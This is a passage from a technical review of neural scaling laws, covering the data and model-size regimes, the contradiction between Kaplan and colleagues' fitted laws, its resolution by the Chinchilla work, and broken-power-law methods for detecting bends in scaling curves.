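In the resolution-limited regimes, the model improves by capturing finer detail. If the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, halving the distance from a new example to its nearest training example takes 2^d times as much data (about 1,000 times when d is 10). For networks that approximate a smooth function with flat pieces, the squared error typically falls as the fourth power of this distance, so the scaling exponent is 4/d.

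In the variance-limited regimes, the loss is already close to the limit imposed by the fixed resource. The remaining gap comes from chance differences between training sets or between random starting weights, and it shrinks with an exponent of 1 in dataset size or width. Only this gap follows the power law, so the total loss levels off. In a deep network, width grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the exponent for parameters is 1/2.

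The exponent changes when the growing resource overtakes the fixed one, which moves the model from a resolution-limited to a variance-limited regime. Maloney and colleagues' formula includes this transition: when the dataset size T is much larger than the model size N, the part of the loss that still depends on T is proportional to 1/T. The standard formula omits the transition, because its data term keeps the exponent β however much data a small model sees. With β = 0.3658, ten times as much data reduces that term by 57 percent, compared with 90 percent for an exponent of 1.

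Developers can anticipate this change because they choose both the model size and the amount of data, and they can avoid it by increasing the two together in the right proportion. Switching between the two resolution-limited regimes does not necessarily change the exponent. In the linear models that Bahri and colleagues solve, the same spectrum controls the loss whether data or model size is the limit, so the two exponents are equal.

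Their experiments support the exponent of 1 across several network designs and image datasets. The exponent of 4/d held closely when they generated the training data with another network and could choose d, but the relationship was less clear for standard image datasets. Merging the categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding random noise to the images changed it strongly. Developers who change their data between the small runs and the large one may therefore change the exponent.

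### When rare features make data the limit

The two resolution-limited exponents differ if many features are absent from most examples. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, modify the problem of Maloney and colleagues so that feature j appears with probability j^(-(α₁+1)). Their example is a very rare medical term that is highly informative when it occurs. A model cannot learn the weight of a feature that never appears in its training data, however many parameters it has.

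In the main numerical example, feature j appears in one of every j² examples. The number of features seen at least once is about 1.77 times the square root of the number of examples, so a million examples contain only about 1,800 distinct features. The exponent is 2.3 when model size limits the loss and 1.15 when data does. With a million examples, the loss would fall steeply as N increased, then stop improving soon after N passed 1,800. Someone who compared N with the number of examples would think this limit was still hundreds of times away.

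The useful measurement here is how many new features appear as the dataset grows. For language models, this would first require a way to identify the features. Sous and Winer suggest sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable features from a network's activity, but leave tests on transformers, the usual design for language models, to future work. They did find a similar difference in a small nonlinear network, where the exponents were about 1.5 and 1.2. Their theory assumes that M is far larger than N and the dataset, so it covers the switch between exponents but not the point where the power law finally ends.

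### Clusters of related tasks

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) uses percolation theory to try to explain why data should have a power-law structure. Percolation theory describes the clusters that form when neighbouring points on a grid are connected at random. In Brill's model, two neighbouring data points are connected if the same rule gives the right answer for both, so each cluster is a separate subtask. At a critical density of connections, the cluster sizes follow a power law.

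A growing model reduces its loss by learning more clusters and by modelling each one more accurately, and the slower process determines the exponent. For high-dimensional data at the critical density, learning more clusters gives an exponent of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data. The exponent for modelling each cluster depends on how well the network approximates functions. Above the critical density, one giant cluster dominates, and the exponent depends on its dimension instead.

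Brill tested these predictions on simulated clusters, using a method that predicts from the nearest training example. Here the two processes have the same data exponent, 0.5, so the theory adds a logarithmic factor to the power law. The predicted local slope rises from 0.39 at a thousand examples to 0.44 at a million and 0.46 at a billion. The slope can therefore drift gradually over six orders of magnitude without any break, even after the floor is subtracted.

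The theory is not yet precise enough to predict the exponents of language models. It gives a data exponent of 0.5, higher than the 0.37 that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained. For model size, it gives an exponent of either 1 or about 0.39, depending on how parameters translate into the theory's measure of model capacity, while the observed exponent is 0.35. One would need to measure the distribution of cluster sizes, but Brill leaves the search for such clusters in natural data to future work.

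### Statistics that can be measured in text

For a very simple language model, counting the distinct tokens in the training text shows where the power law ends. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. It represents every token by a list of N random numbers, where N is the model's width, and learns to turn that list into a prediction. The excess loss on the training text reaches zero once N equals the number of distinct tokens in that text. WikiText-2 has a vocabulary of 33,277 tokens, so a width of 33,277 is always enough for that dataset. Their experiments on WikiText-2 and on a much larger collection of web pages closely matched the predicted curves.

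This count of distinct tokens is little help in estimating how much structure a modern language model has left to learn. Such a model predicts from long passages, and the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling laws from how the statistics of text change with its length. Under Zipf's law, word frequencies follow a power law, and under Heaps' law, the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of its length. A neural scaling law follows if the total information in a text grows in a similar way, which is Hilberg's hypothesis. Developers can plot vocabulary growth for their own text. If it departs from a power law, one of the derivation's assumptions fails, but the plot alone would not show where the loss curve bends.

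Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict the data exponent from two measured quantities. The first, β, describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. The second, γ, describes how quickly the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The derivation has three steps:

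1. The correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(-β), while the random error in measuring it from D tokens is proportional to D^(-1/2).
2. A model can use a correlation only if it stands out from this error, so the longest usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)).
3. The remaining uncertainty at distance n exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(-γ), so the loss approaches its floor as D^(-γ/(2β)).

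The predicted exponent closely matched results from small GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, and on Wikipedia articles. The match depends on models quickly learning to use the text within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for shallow networks and some older methods.

The theory also predicts that the power law ends when the usable distance reaches the model's context length, the fixed number of preceding tokens it can read. More data can then no longer extend the usable distance, so performance plateaus. The amount of data needed to reach this plateau grows as the context length to the power 2β. If β were 1, for example, doubling the context length would quadruple the data needed.

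β is the most practical quantity in these theories to check before a large run, because it requires only counts of token pairs, whereas γ has to be estimated from trained models. Detecting a correlation at a long distance takes roughly as much text as a model needs to exploit it, so the text used for the small runs is not enough to check the distances that only the large run would reach. But a developer who has already collected the text for the large run can measure the correlations in all of it and see whether they still follow the same power law at those distances.

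## Contradictions between fitted laws as a sign of breakdown

A developer who has fitted several scaling laws can check them against each other without training more models. If one law predicts a loss that another rules out, at least one of them must fail at or before the scale where they conflict. Kaplan and colleagues found such a conflict among their own laws in 2020. The conflict gave only an upper bound on the scale at which the predictions go wrong, and later work showed that this bound was loose.

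### Two laws that cross

Kaplan and colleagues measured compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. The conflict involves three fitted relations, with C in petaflop-days:

- The compute law gives the loss of a run that splits its compute optimally: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050.
- The data law gives the loss that a large model reaches on D tokens if training continues until the test loss stops improving: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095.
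- The recipe gives the optimal split: N = 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73 and D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27.

Under this recipe, most extra compute goes into a larger model, and the dataset grows slowly. Substituting the recipe's dataset size D into the data law gives a loss that falls only as C^(-0.026), which Kaplan and colleagues round to C^(-0.03). The loss predicted by the compute law falls about twice as fast, so it eventually drops below the data law's prediction. The compute law cannot hold past that point, because a run that sees each token once should not reach a lower loss than a model that has learned all it can from the same tokens.

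| Compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, compute law | Loss, data law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

With these constants, the curves cross at about 11,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.67. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at roughly 10^4 petaflop-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters. Training one for their standard 131 billion tokens would take about 14 petaflop-days, so the crossing lay at some 800 times the compute of their experiments.

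### How far the crossing moves

At 1 petaflop-day, the compute law predicts a loss 25 percent above the data law's. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the ratio between the two predictions by only about 5 percent, so a small change in either slope greatly changes where the laws cross. If the compute exponent were 0.055 instead of 0.050, with the same predicted loss at 1 petaflop-day, the crossing would move from 11,000 petaflop-days down to 2,300. With an exponent of 0.045, it would move up to about 120,000.

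An error of 0.005 is realistic, since Kaplan and colleagues measured the compute exponent as 0.050 but derived 0.054 from another of their fits. Their other constants vary too. Their passage on the contradiction gives the recipe for data as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, which puts the crossing at about 110,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.49. When they fitted model size and data together, the data law had an exponent of 0.103 and a constant of 1.8 × 10^13. Combined with the recipe listed above, these values put the crossing at 260,000 petaflop-days and a loss of 1.42. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, and these recalculations suggest that the uncertainty is, if anything, slightly larger.

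The data law is also an uncertain limit. Kaplan and colleagues measured it with a single model of about 700 million parameters and did not tune the model's regularisation (the measures that protect against overfitting) for each dataset size. Better regularisation might lower the loss reached on the same tokens, and the crossing would then occur at a larger scale.

Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so only the position of the crossing is informative. Finding that position requires extrapolating both lines.

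### The same conflict in images and stellar spectra

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found the same inconsistency in models that generate images of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 pixels. For the larger images, the optimal model size grew as C^0.74, so the data grew only as C^0.26, almost exactly as for language. The paper concluded that the data law, the compute law or the recipe had to break down at or before the crossing. To show how uncertain the crossing's position was, it varied the exponent for model size by 5 percent in each direction, and the projections were extremely sensitive to this change.

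The image laws conflicted even though they included a loss floor, which the language laws did not, so adding a floor does not by itself remove the conflict. The data and compute laws gave similar floors, at 2,013 and 2,023 nats per image for 16 × 16 images and 599 and 602 for 8 × 8 images. Two laws can therefore predict nearly the same floor and still give conflicting predictions of how the loss approaches it.

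Henighan and colleagues suggested an explanation. Larger models learn more from each pass through the data, so their learning curves move closer to the data law. Eventually the curves might merge with it, and the compute law would then bend to follow the data law. They added that this might change the best balance between model size and data.

Różański and Ting (2025) used a crossing of this kind for planning in *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra*. They trained networks to reproduce the output of slow physical simulations of starlight. With models trained until they stopped improving, the squared error fell as D^(-1.34), where D is the number of simulated spectra. This is the data limit. Along the compute-optimal line, the error fell as C^(-0.87) and D grew as C^0.38, where C is compute, so the error fell as D^(-2.3). Because this is steeper than the data limit, the two laws must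 meet, at about 3 million spectra, an error of 10^(-8) and a model with a billion parameters. Beyond that point, Różański and Ting expect accuracy to keep improving, but at the slower, data-limited rate.

They had 100,000 spectra and fitted the compute-optimal line only to runs below 10^17 FLOPs, but their formulas put the crossing at about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, 5,000 times higher. The data limit may also be too pessimistic, because models trained on all 100,000 spectra were still improving with more compute. The estimate has some independent support, though, because an error of 10^(-8) is already close to the numerical precision of the simulations, so accuracy could not improve much further in any case.

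### Which law was wrong

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute (C) in three ways and found that data should grow as C^0.50, C^0.51 or C^0.54, about as fast as parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from the near-equality of the fitted exponents α and β that the best number of tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at about 20, hardly changes with scale. Under the recipe of Kaplan and colleagues, this number drops from 15 at 1 petaflop-day to 0.2 at 10,000. Their recipe would give a trillion-parameter model about 240 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues projected that it needs 21.2 trillion.

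Replacing the recipe while keeping the other two laws shows that the recipe caused the contradiction. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the dataset is about 18 billion tokens at 1 petaflop-day and grows as C^0.49. Under the data law, the loss can then fall as C^(-0.046), nearly as fast as the compute law's C^(-0.050), and the crossing moves from about 10^4 petaflop-days to more than 10^25.

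The other two laws must still fail long before the new crossing, because neither has a floor on the loss. At the crossing, both predict a loss of about 0.14 nats per token, which is far too low for natural text. Comparing the two laws cannot reveal this fault because they share it.

The recipe had also gone wrong well before the original crossing. Assuming the refitted formula is correct, the two recipes recommend the same model size at about 0.1 petaflop-days. By 2.5 petaflop-days, the older recipe recommends a model twice as large as it should be, and by about 4, the model it recommends has a loss 1 percent higher than necessary. These figures are rough, because the two groups used different text and counted parameters differently. By these estimates, the breakdown scale for a 1 percent error is almost 3,000 times below the crossing and within the range of compute that Kaplan and colleagues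 had studied. For Fermi's theory, the corresponding factor was about 80.

The consequences were large by the time anyone trained near the crossing. Gopher used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, or about 6,700 petaflop-days. For that budget, Kaplan and colleagues' recipe gives about 800 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 40 to 70 billion. According to the refitted formula, the larger model would reach a loss of 2.04 instead of 1.97, and a well-balanced run could reach 2.04 with less than a sixth of the compute.

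A second contradiction in Kaplan and colleagues' results correctly suggested that data should grow faster with compute than their recipe prescribed. In their overfitting experiments, a model needed at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to come within 0.02 of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. If N grows as C^0.73, this requirement grows as C^0.54, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. The recipe provides too little data to meet the requirement beyond 0.3 or 4 petaflop-days, depending on which version of the recipe one uses. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the two growth rates conflicted, but they had no strong reason to think the requirement was the better guide, because it applied to models trained to convergence and their compute-optimal runs stopped much earlier.

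### Why the recipe was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues scheduled this decay over about 130 billion tokens but read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training.

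Two groups tested this explanation in 2024 and found that the schedule mattered little. In the step-by-step corrections by Porian and colleagues, described earlier, matching the decay to each run had less effect than fixing the compute count, the warmup or the optimiser settings. The long warmup distorted the result because small models had to train on more tokens than would otherwise have been optimal just to finish it. This made the optimal amount of data too high at small scale, so it appeared to grow too slowly. On one dataset, the optimal number of tokens per parameter ranged from 8 to 1,536 before the corrections and from 14 to 16 after all of them.

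Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the refitted Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used, then analysed the curves without counting the embeddings. This gave an exponent of 0.78 for model size, although the formula that generated the curves has an exponent of 0.51.

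They checked this by training five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Using several matched learning-rate schedules for each model instead of one raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that it should fall.

Pearce and Song come close to the published 0.73 by reproducing the counting error alone, but Kaplan and colleagues obtained that value only after correcting an initial 0.88 for batch size. Porian and colleagues reproduced both numbers, getting 0.72 for the corrected one by combining well-tuned optimiser settings with the original counting and warmup errors. Their experiments therefore explain more of how the published value arose, but both groups agree that the break came mainly from procedure.

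The faulty power law fit the data well despite these errors. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, it explained more than 99.7 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the optimal model size, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for its exponent did not extend below 0.82. Kaplan and colleagues had also checked the recipe for consistency by deriving an exponent for model size from their learning curves. They got 0.71, close to the 0.73 they measured directly. But both numbers came from runs with the same warmup and way of counting, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

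Porian and colleagues found that errors in the compute law nearly cancelled. The long warmup and large batches made the losses of small models too high, while leaving out the last layer made their compute look too low, so the curve of loss against compute nearly matched the fully corrected one. The errors did not cancel in the recipe for dividing compute between model size and data, so a forecast of the loss could look accurate even though the recommended way to achieve it was badly wrong.

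Leaving embeddings out of the compute count also helped to hide the loss floor. When Pearce and Song fitted their simulated losses against this count, a power law with no floor matched well over the range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. Its exponent was 0.069, near the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues reported before correcting for batch size. But the simulated losses had a floor of 1.817 and an exponent of 0.178 above it. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well only in the experiment with tuned settings. They suggest that a predictable loss curve is a sign of good tuning.

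The explanation for the image models is less clear. Porian and colleagues point out that Henighan and colleagues made the same counting and warmup errors, although Henighan and colleagues did tune the optimiser for smaller models. Finding the contradiction in a second domain was therefore not independent evidence of a limit on scaling. But nobody has repeated the step-by-step correction for those image models, and Porian and colleagues leave open whether the Chinchilla result holds for vision.

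### Does the crossing mark the entropy of language?

Beyond the crossing, data would have to grow much faster with model size than before. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. Its loss, about 1.7 nats per token, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, which is the loss floor.

Later estimates of the floor look similar to the loss at the crossing, but are not directly comparable with it, because loss per token depends on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gives a floor of 1.69, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 1.82. Kaplan and colleagues used web pages linked from Reddit and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues used a different collection and a vocabulary of 32,000. The loss at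 the crossing also varies from 1.42 to 1.74 depending on which of the constants above one chooses.

The argument behind the conjecture treats the crossing as a property of language, but correcting the recipe moves the crossing by more than 20 orders of magnitude without changing the text. Nothing special happens at the original crossing in the refitted formula either. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens would have a loss of about 1.93, still 0.12 above the floor, mostly because of too little data. Henighan and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote later in 2020 that even the results of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did not allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. The entropy may still turn out to be near 1.7 for that text and vocabulary, but the crossing is not evidence for that value.

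### Looking for contradictions in current laws

Developers who fit a single formula for L(N, D) can't use contradictions between laws to detect a breakdown. In the standard formula, the loss at any finite N is higher than the loss an infinitely large model would reach on the same data, so a compute law derived from it can never cross the data law. This follows from the algebra and would be true even if the formula were wrong.

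Comparing estimates is useful only if they could have disagreed. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. Reading the best size directly from training curves gave an exponent of 0.50, with a range of 0.488 to 0.502, while fitting the standard formula gave 0.46, with a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Because the ranges do not overlap, developers could tell without extra training runs that at least one range was too narrow or one method was biased. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the discrepancy to an error in the formula's fit, and their corrected exponent is 0.51.

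One can also test whether extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models, as the standard formula implies by adding separate terms for model size and data. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skaling* on 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Across the whole grid of model and data sizes, increasing both together usually lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The standard formula fitted well in the middle of the grid but was off by several percent at the corners, where models were very large or very small for their amount of data.

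They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power k, which restores the kind of interaction that Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula had:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the standard formula. On the 404-run grid, the new version reduced the average error from 1.5 to 0.5 percent for larger models and from 2.0 to 0.9 percent for longer training. For runs beyond the grid in both model size and training length, the error fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent on their own grid, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent on the other. These tests used only three and seven runs, respectively.

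The two formulas predict similar losses over most of the grid, but at the compute of the largest current models, which lies beyond the grid, their optimal numbers of tokens per parameter differ by a factor of 100. Videau and colleagues report that their formula follows the measured optimum more closely, though those measurements come from much smaller runs. Developers also often choose to train small models on far more than the optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to use. They then rely on predictions at the corners of the grid, where the standard formula fits worst.

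The error bars of a single fit do not reveal this kind of problem. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula and the standard one to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used both to predict runs with other ratios. The fits implied almost the same uncertainty, 0.049 for the Kaplan formula and 0.048 for the standard one, but the typical errors were far larger, at 0.37 and 0.24. Part of the Kaplan formula's extra error came from fits in which the optimiser had barely moved some constants from their starting values.

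A developer can fit several plausible formulas to the same small runs and find the compute at which the resulting recommendations differ by more than the plan allows. The formulas usually diverge this much well before any of them predicts something impossible, so this check gives an earlier warning than waiting for fitted laws to cross. It cannot show which formula is right or detect a change that all of them leave out.

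## Broken power laws and the search for a bend in the data

Developers can look for a bend directly by fitting a formula whose exponent can change. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broken power law for neural networks, which joins power-law segments at points estimated from the data. Astrophysicists already used equivalent formulas for various physical phenomena.

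### The formula and its constants

Let y be a loss, an error rate or another score, and let x be the quantity that grows, such as parameters, data, compute or training steps. The formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ fᵢ)

where the product has one factor for each of n breaks.

- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows. When y is the loss, it is the loss floor.
- b sets the height of the curve.
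- c₀ is the exponent of the first segment.
- dᵢ is the scale at which the ith break occurs.
- cᵢ is the change in the exponent at that break. A positive value makes the curve fall faster afterwards, and a negative value makes it fall more slowly or rise.
- fᵢ sets the width of the break. A small value gives a sharp corner and a large one a gradual bend.

With no breaks, the formula is the familiar power law with a floor. With one break, x/d is close to zero at small scales, so the bracket is close to 1 and leaves only b x^(−c₀). At large scales the 1 becomes negligible, so the bracket contributes a factor of (x/d)^(−c₁) and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁.

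One formula can therefore describe all four kinds of failure from the first section. If c₀ + c₁ is zero, the curve levels off, and if it is negative, the curve reverses. Any other value changes the exponent, and a large positive c₁ with a small f produces a jump. The formula has three constants without a break, six with one break and nine with two, so a developer with five small runs cannot determine all the constants for even one break.

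### How early a bend becomes visible

The local slope shows how much warning each kind of break gives. For one break, subtracting a and taking logarithms gives

ln(y − a) = ln b − c₀ ln x − c₁ f ln(1 + u), with u = (x/d)^(1/f)

Differentiating with respect to ln x gives the local slope:

−c₀ − c₁ u/(1 + u)

The fraction u/(1 + u) is the share of the slope change that has happened by scale x. It is one-half at the break for any width f, but below the break it depends strongly on f.

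| Scale relative to the break | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00000001% |
| One-tenth | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| One-half | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| At the break | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times | 91% | 99% | 99.999% |

A break completes a tenth of its slope change at 11 percent of the break scale when f = 1 and at 64 percent when f = 0.2.

Suppose that the exponent drops from 0.2 to 0.1 at 10^22 FLOPs, and that a developer has runs at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs and knows the exact floor. The developer fits a straight line to the logarithm of the excess loss (the loss above the floor) and extends it to 10^24 FLOPs. The true excess loss there is 55 percent higher than the forecast if the break is smooth (f = 1), and 58 percent higher if it is sharp (f = 0.2). In the small runs, the smooth break moves the three points off the best line by up to 0.25 percent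 of the excess loss, while the sharp break moves them by less than one part in a million. Even the smooth break would be hard to see, because random variation between runs can easily be larger than 0.25 percent.

Some breaks are much more gradual than either of these. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* shows that a sum of two power laws is a broken power law whose width depends on the size of the slope change (f = 1/|c₁| in the notation used here). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* used such a sum, with exponents of 0.21 and 0.03, which imply an f of about 5.6. The middle 80 percent of that slope change spans more than ten orders of magnitude of compute.

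This kind of break appears when a law omits a term that shrinks more slowly than the others. The omitted term affects even the smallest runs, so the data contain plenty of evidence of it, but over any range of runs that is practical to train, the curve resembles a single power law approaching a floor. In the optimiser study, the fitted exponent of the single law ranged from about 0.048 to about 0.074 depending on the floor assumed.

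### Extrapolating past a known break

Caballero and colleagues tested their formula on a public benchmark of scaling curves by fitting it to the smaller scales of each curve and measuring the error at the larger ones. They compared it with a pure power law, a power law with a floor, and two formulas that also allow for a slow start near the level of random guessing.

| Curves | Broken power law gave the best extrapolation | Next best formula |
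|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification tasks | 69.44% | 13.89% |
| 20 language tasks | 75% | 10% |

The gains were largest for image classification. For one image network that learned new categories from ten examples each, the broken power law had a typical error of about 0.7 percent, compared with 3 percent for the next best formula and 13 percent for a pure power law. But it failed on some tasks. For one network on Caltech101, another set of images, its error exceeded 20 percent, compared with about 13 percent for a pure power law.

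The broken power law barely improved predictions of language model loss, the quantity that developers usually extrapolate. The benchmark has five such curves, which track loss as the training set grows, for models with 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters. The broken power law was best on three of them, but an ordinary power law with a floor was never more than 0.07 percentage points worse. Leaving out the floor raised the error far more, to between 0.6 and 1.7 percent.

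By default, each of Caballero and colleagues' plots covers the region around one break, and that break is among or next to the points used for fitting. The tests therefore measure how well the formula extends a curve whose latest break has already begun to appear, not whether it can predict a break in advance.

### The four-digit addition test

To find out how close the data must come to a sharp break, Caballero and colleagues trained a very small, one-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Performance improved slowly up to a break at about 415 examples, then much faster. They averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size to reduce random variation.

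The fitted formula extrapolated accurately only when the data included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the break scale. A second test replaced the measurements with noise-free points from the fitted formula itself, as if infinitely many runs had been averaged. Those points still had to reach the break, at about 415 examples, for the extrapolation to be accurate.

In principle, a noiseless stretch of the curve is enough to determine all the constants. But below a sharp break, the term that describes the break is too small for a curve-fitting program with limited numerical precision to recover. Repeating runs cannot help a developer whose largest run is far below such a break.

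Caballero and colleagues also report accurate extrapolations over very long ranges, in one case to more than 100,000 times the largest scale used for fitting. This is compatible with the addition test, because a long extrapolation works if the last segment in the data continues to the target, but the fit doesn't guarantee that it will. They acknowledge that no current method can extrapolate past an additional sharp break far enough beyond the data.

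Their long extrapolations were also partly chosen from favourable cases. OpenAI had published GPT-3's task scores for eight model sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the scores of the seven smaller models and predicted those of the largest, which was more than ten times bigger than the next largest, on tasks where scores varied little between runs. They note that many other tasks would need considerably more than seven data points.

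Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) accepted this limit in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, where they trained a neural network to extrapolate scaling curves. They generated artificial curves with up to three breaks and had the network continue each one from a cutoff point. For curves that only fall, they always placed the cutoff after the last break, so the network never had to predict a break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen at an unseen break, and that training on such cases would make the predictions vague and inaccurate.

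They made an exception for rising curves. In double descent, the error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as scale increases. Experience with such curves suggests that a rise will eventually end, so a rising stretch is a sign of another break ahead. If the data end during the rise, a broken power law fitted to them will not predict that break, and the fitted curve will rise forever. A flat stretch is harder to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the curve may have reached its floor or may be about to drop sharply.

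### Testing a set of runs for a bend

A developer looking for a bend should first fit a law that includes a loss floor, because a floor also curves the raw loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. After that fit, several checks can show whether the remaining curvature is real.

If the errors are random, the residuals (the differences between the measured losses and the fitted curve) should scatter above and below zero at every scale. If the curve misses a bend, they vary systematically with scale. In the optimiser study, the single power law predicted losses that were too low at small scales and too high at large ones.

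Such a pattern is weaker evidence when there are fewer runs. Suppose a developer orders nine runs by size and finds three above the curve, three below it and three above it again. If the order were random, the residuals would change sign at most twice about 11 percent of the time. For twelve runs in groups of four, the probability is about 2 percent.

A developer can check for a bend by removing the smallest run, fitting the law again and repeating. If the law holds throughout, the constants should change only by amounts that noise can explain. If poor tuning distorted the smallest runs, the constants should move at first and then settle. If they keep moving in the same direction, the curve is probably still bending at the top of the fitted range, and the forecast is less reliable.

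Each removal also makes the fit less certain. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) describes the same trade-off in another setting, where a cutoff too low includes data that do not follow the power law and one too high leaves too few points. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest completed runs, fitting the rest with different cutoffs, and keeping the cutoff that best predicts the runs set aside. The same procedure can choose the number of breaks.

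Discarding small runs is often harmless, because points below a sharp break may contain no useful information about the segment above it. Small runs help when the new segment has too few points of its own. Caballero and colleagues give examples where only one fitted point was beyond the last break and the earlier points made an accurate extrapolation possible.

In segmented regression, the developer subtracts the floor, fits two straight lines that meet at a break, tries every possible position for the break, and compares the result with a single line. The two lines will always fit at least as well, and trying many positions makes it easier to fit noise, so a fair test needs simulations. The developer generates artificial runs from the single law, adds realistic noise, fits both versions, and counts how often the second line improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. If this happens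 often, the apparent bend is weak evidence of a real one.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) presents a widely used procedure for deciding whether quantities such as city populations follow a power law. It also shows why a straight line on logarithmic axes is poor evidence of one. The paper tested different ways of estimating the exponent on 10,000 artificial values whose true exponent was 2.5. Fitting a line to a histogram gave 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the bins, while maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the data most probable, gave 2.50.

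Their methods apply to how often values of different sizes occur, whereas a scaling law describes how one measurement depends on another. The histogram errors therefore do not carry over to loss curves, but the three steps of the procedure do by analogy:

1. Estimate the exponent together with the smallest scale at which the power law holds.
2. Simulate data from the fitted law and count how often they deviate from their own fit by more than the real data do. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if this happens no more than 10 percent of the time.
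3. Compare the power law with other formulas, since several may pass the second step.

For a scaling law, the second step requires measuring the noise by repeating at least some runs with different random starting weights. With few or noisy runs, almost any smooth formula will pass, so Clauset and colleagues treat a pass as showing only that the data are consistent with a power law.

The third step works only if the power law is compared with a plausible alternative. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared power laws with exponential curves. When the amount of data varied, the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's. This is good evidence against an exponential, but a developer worried about a bend should compare the power law with a broken power law, which is much harder to distinguish from it.

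### The bend in the Chinchilla data

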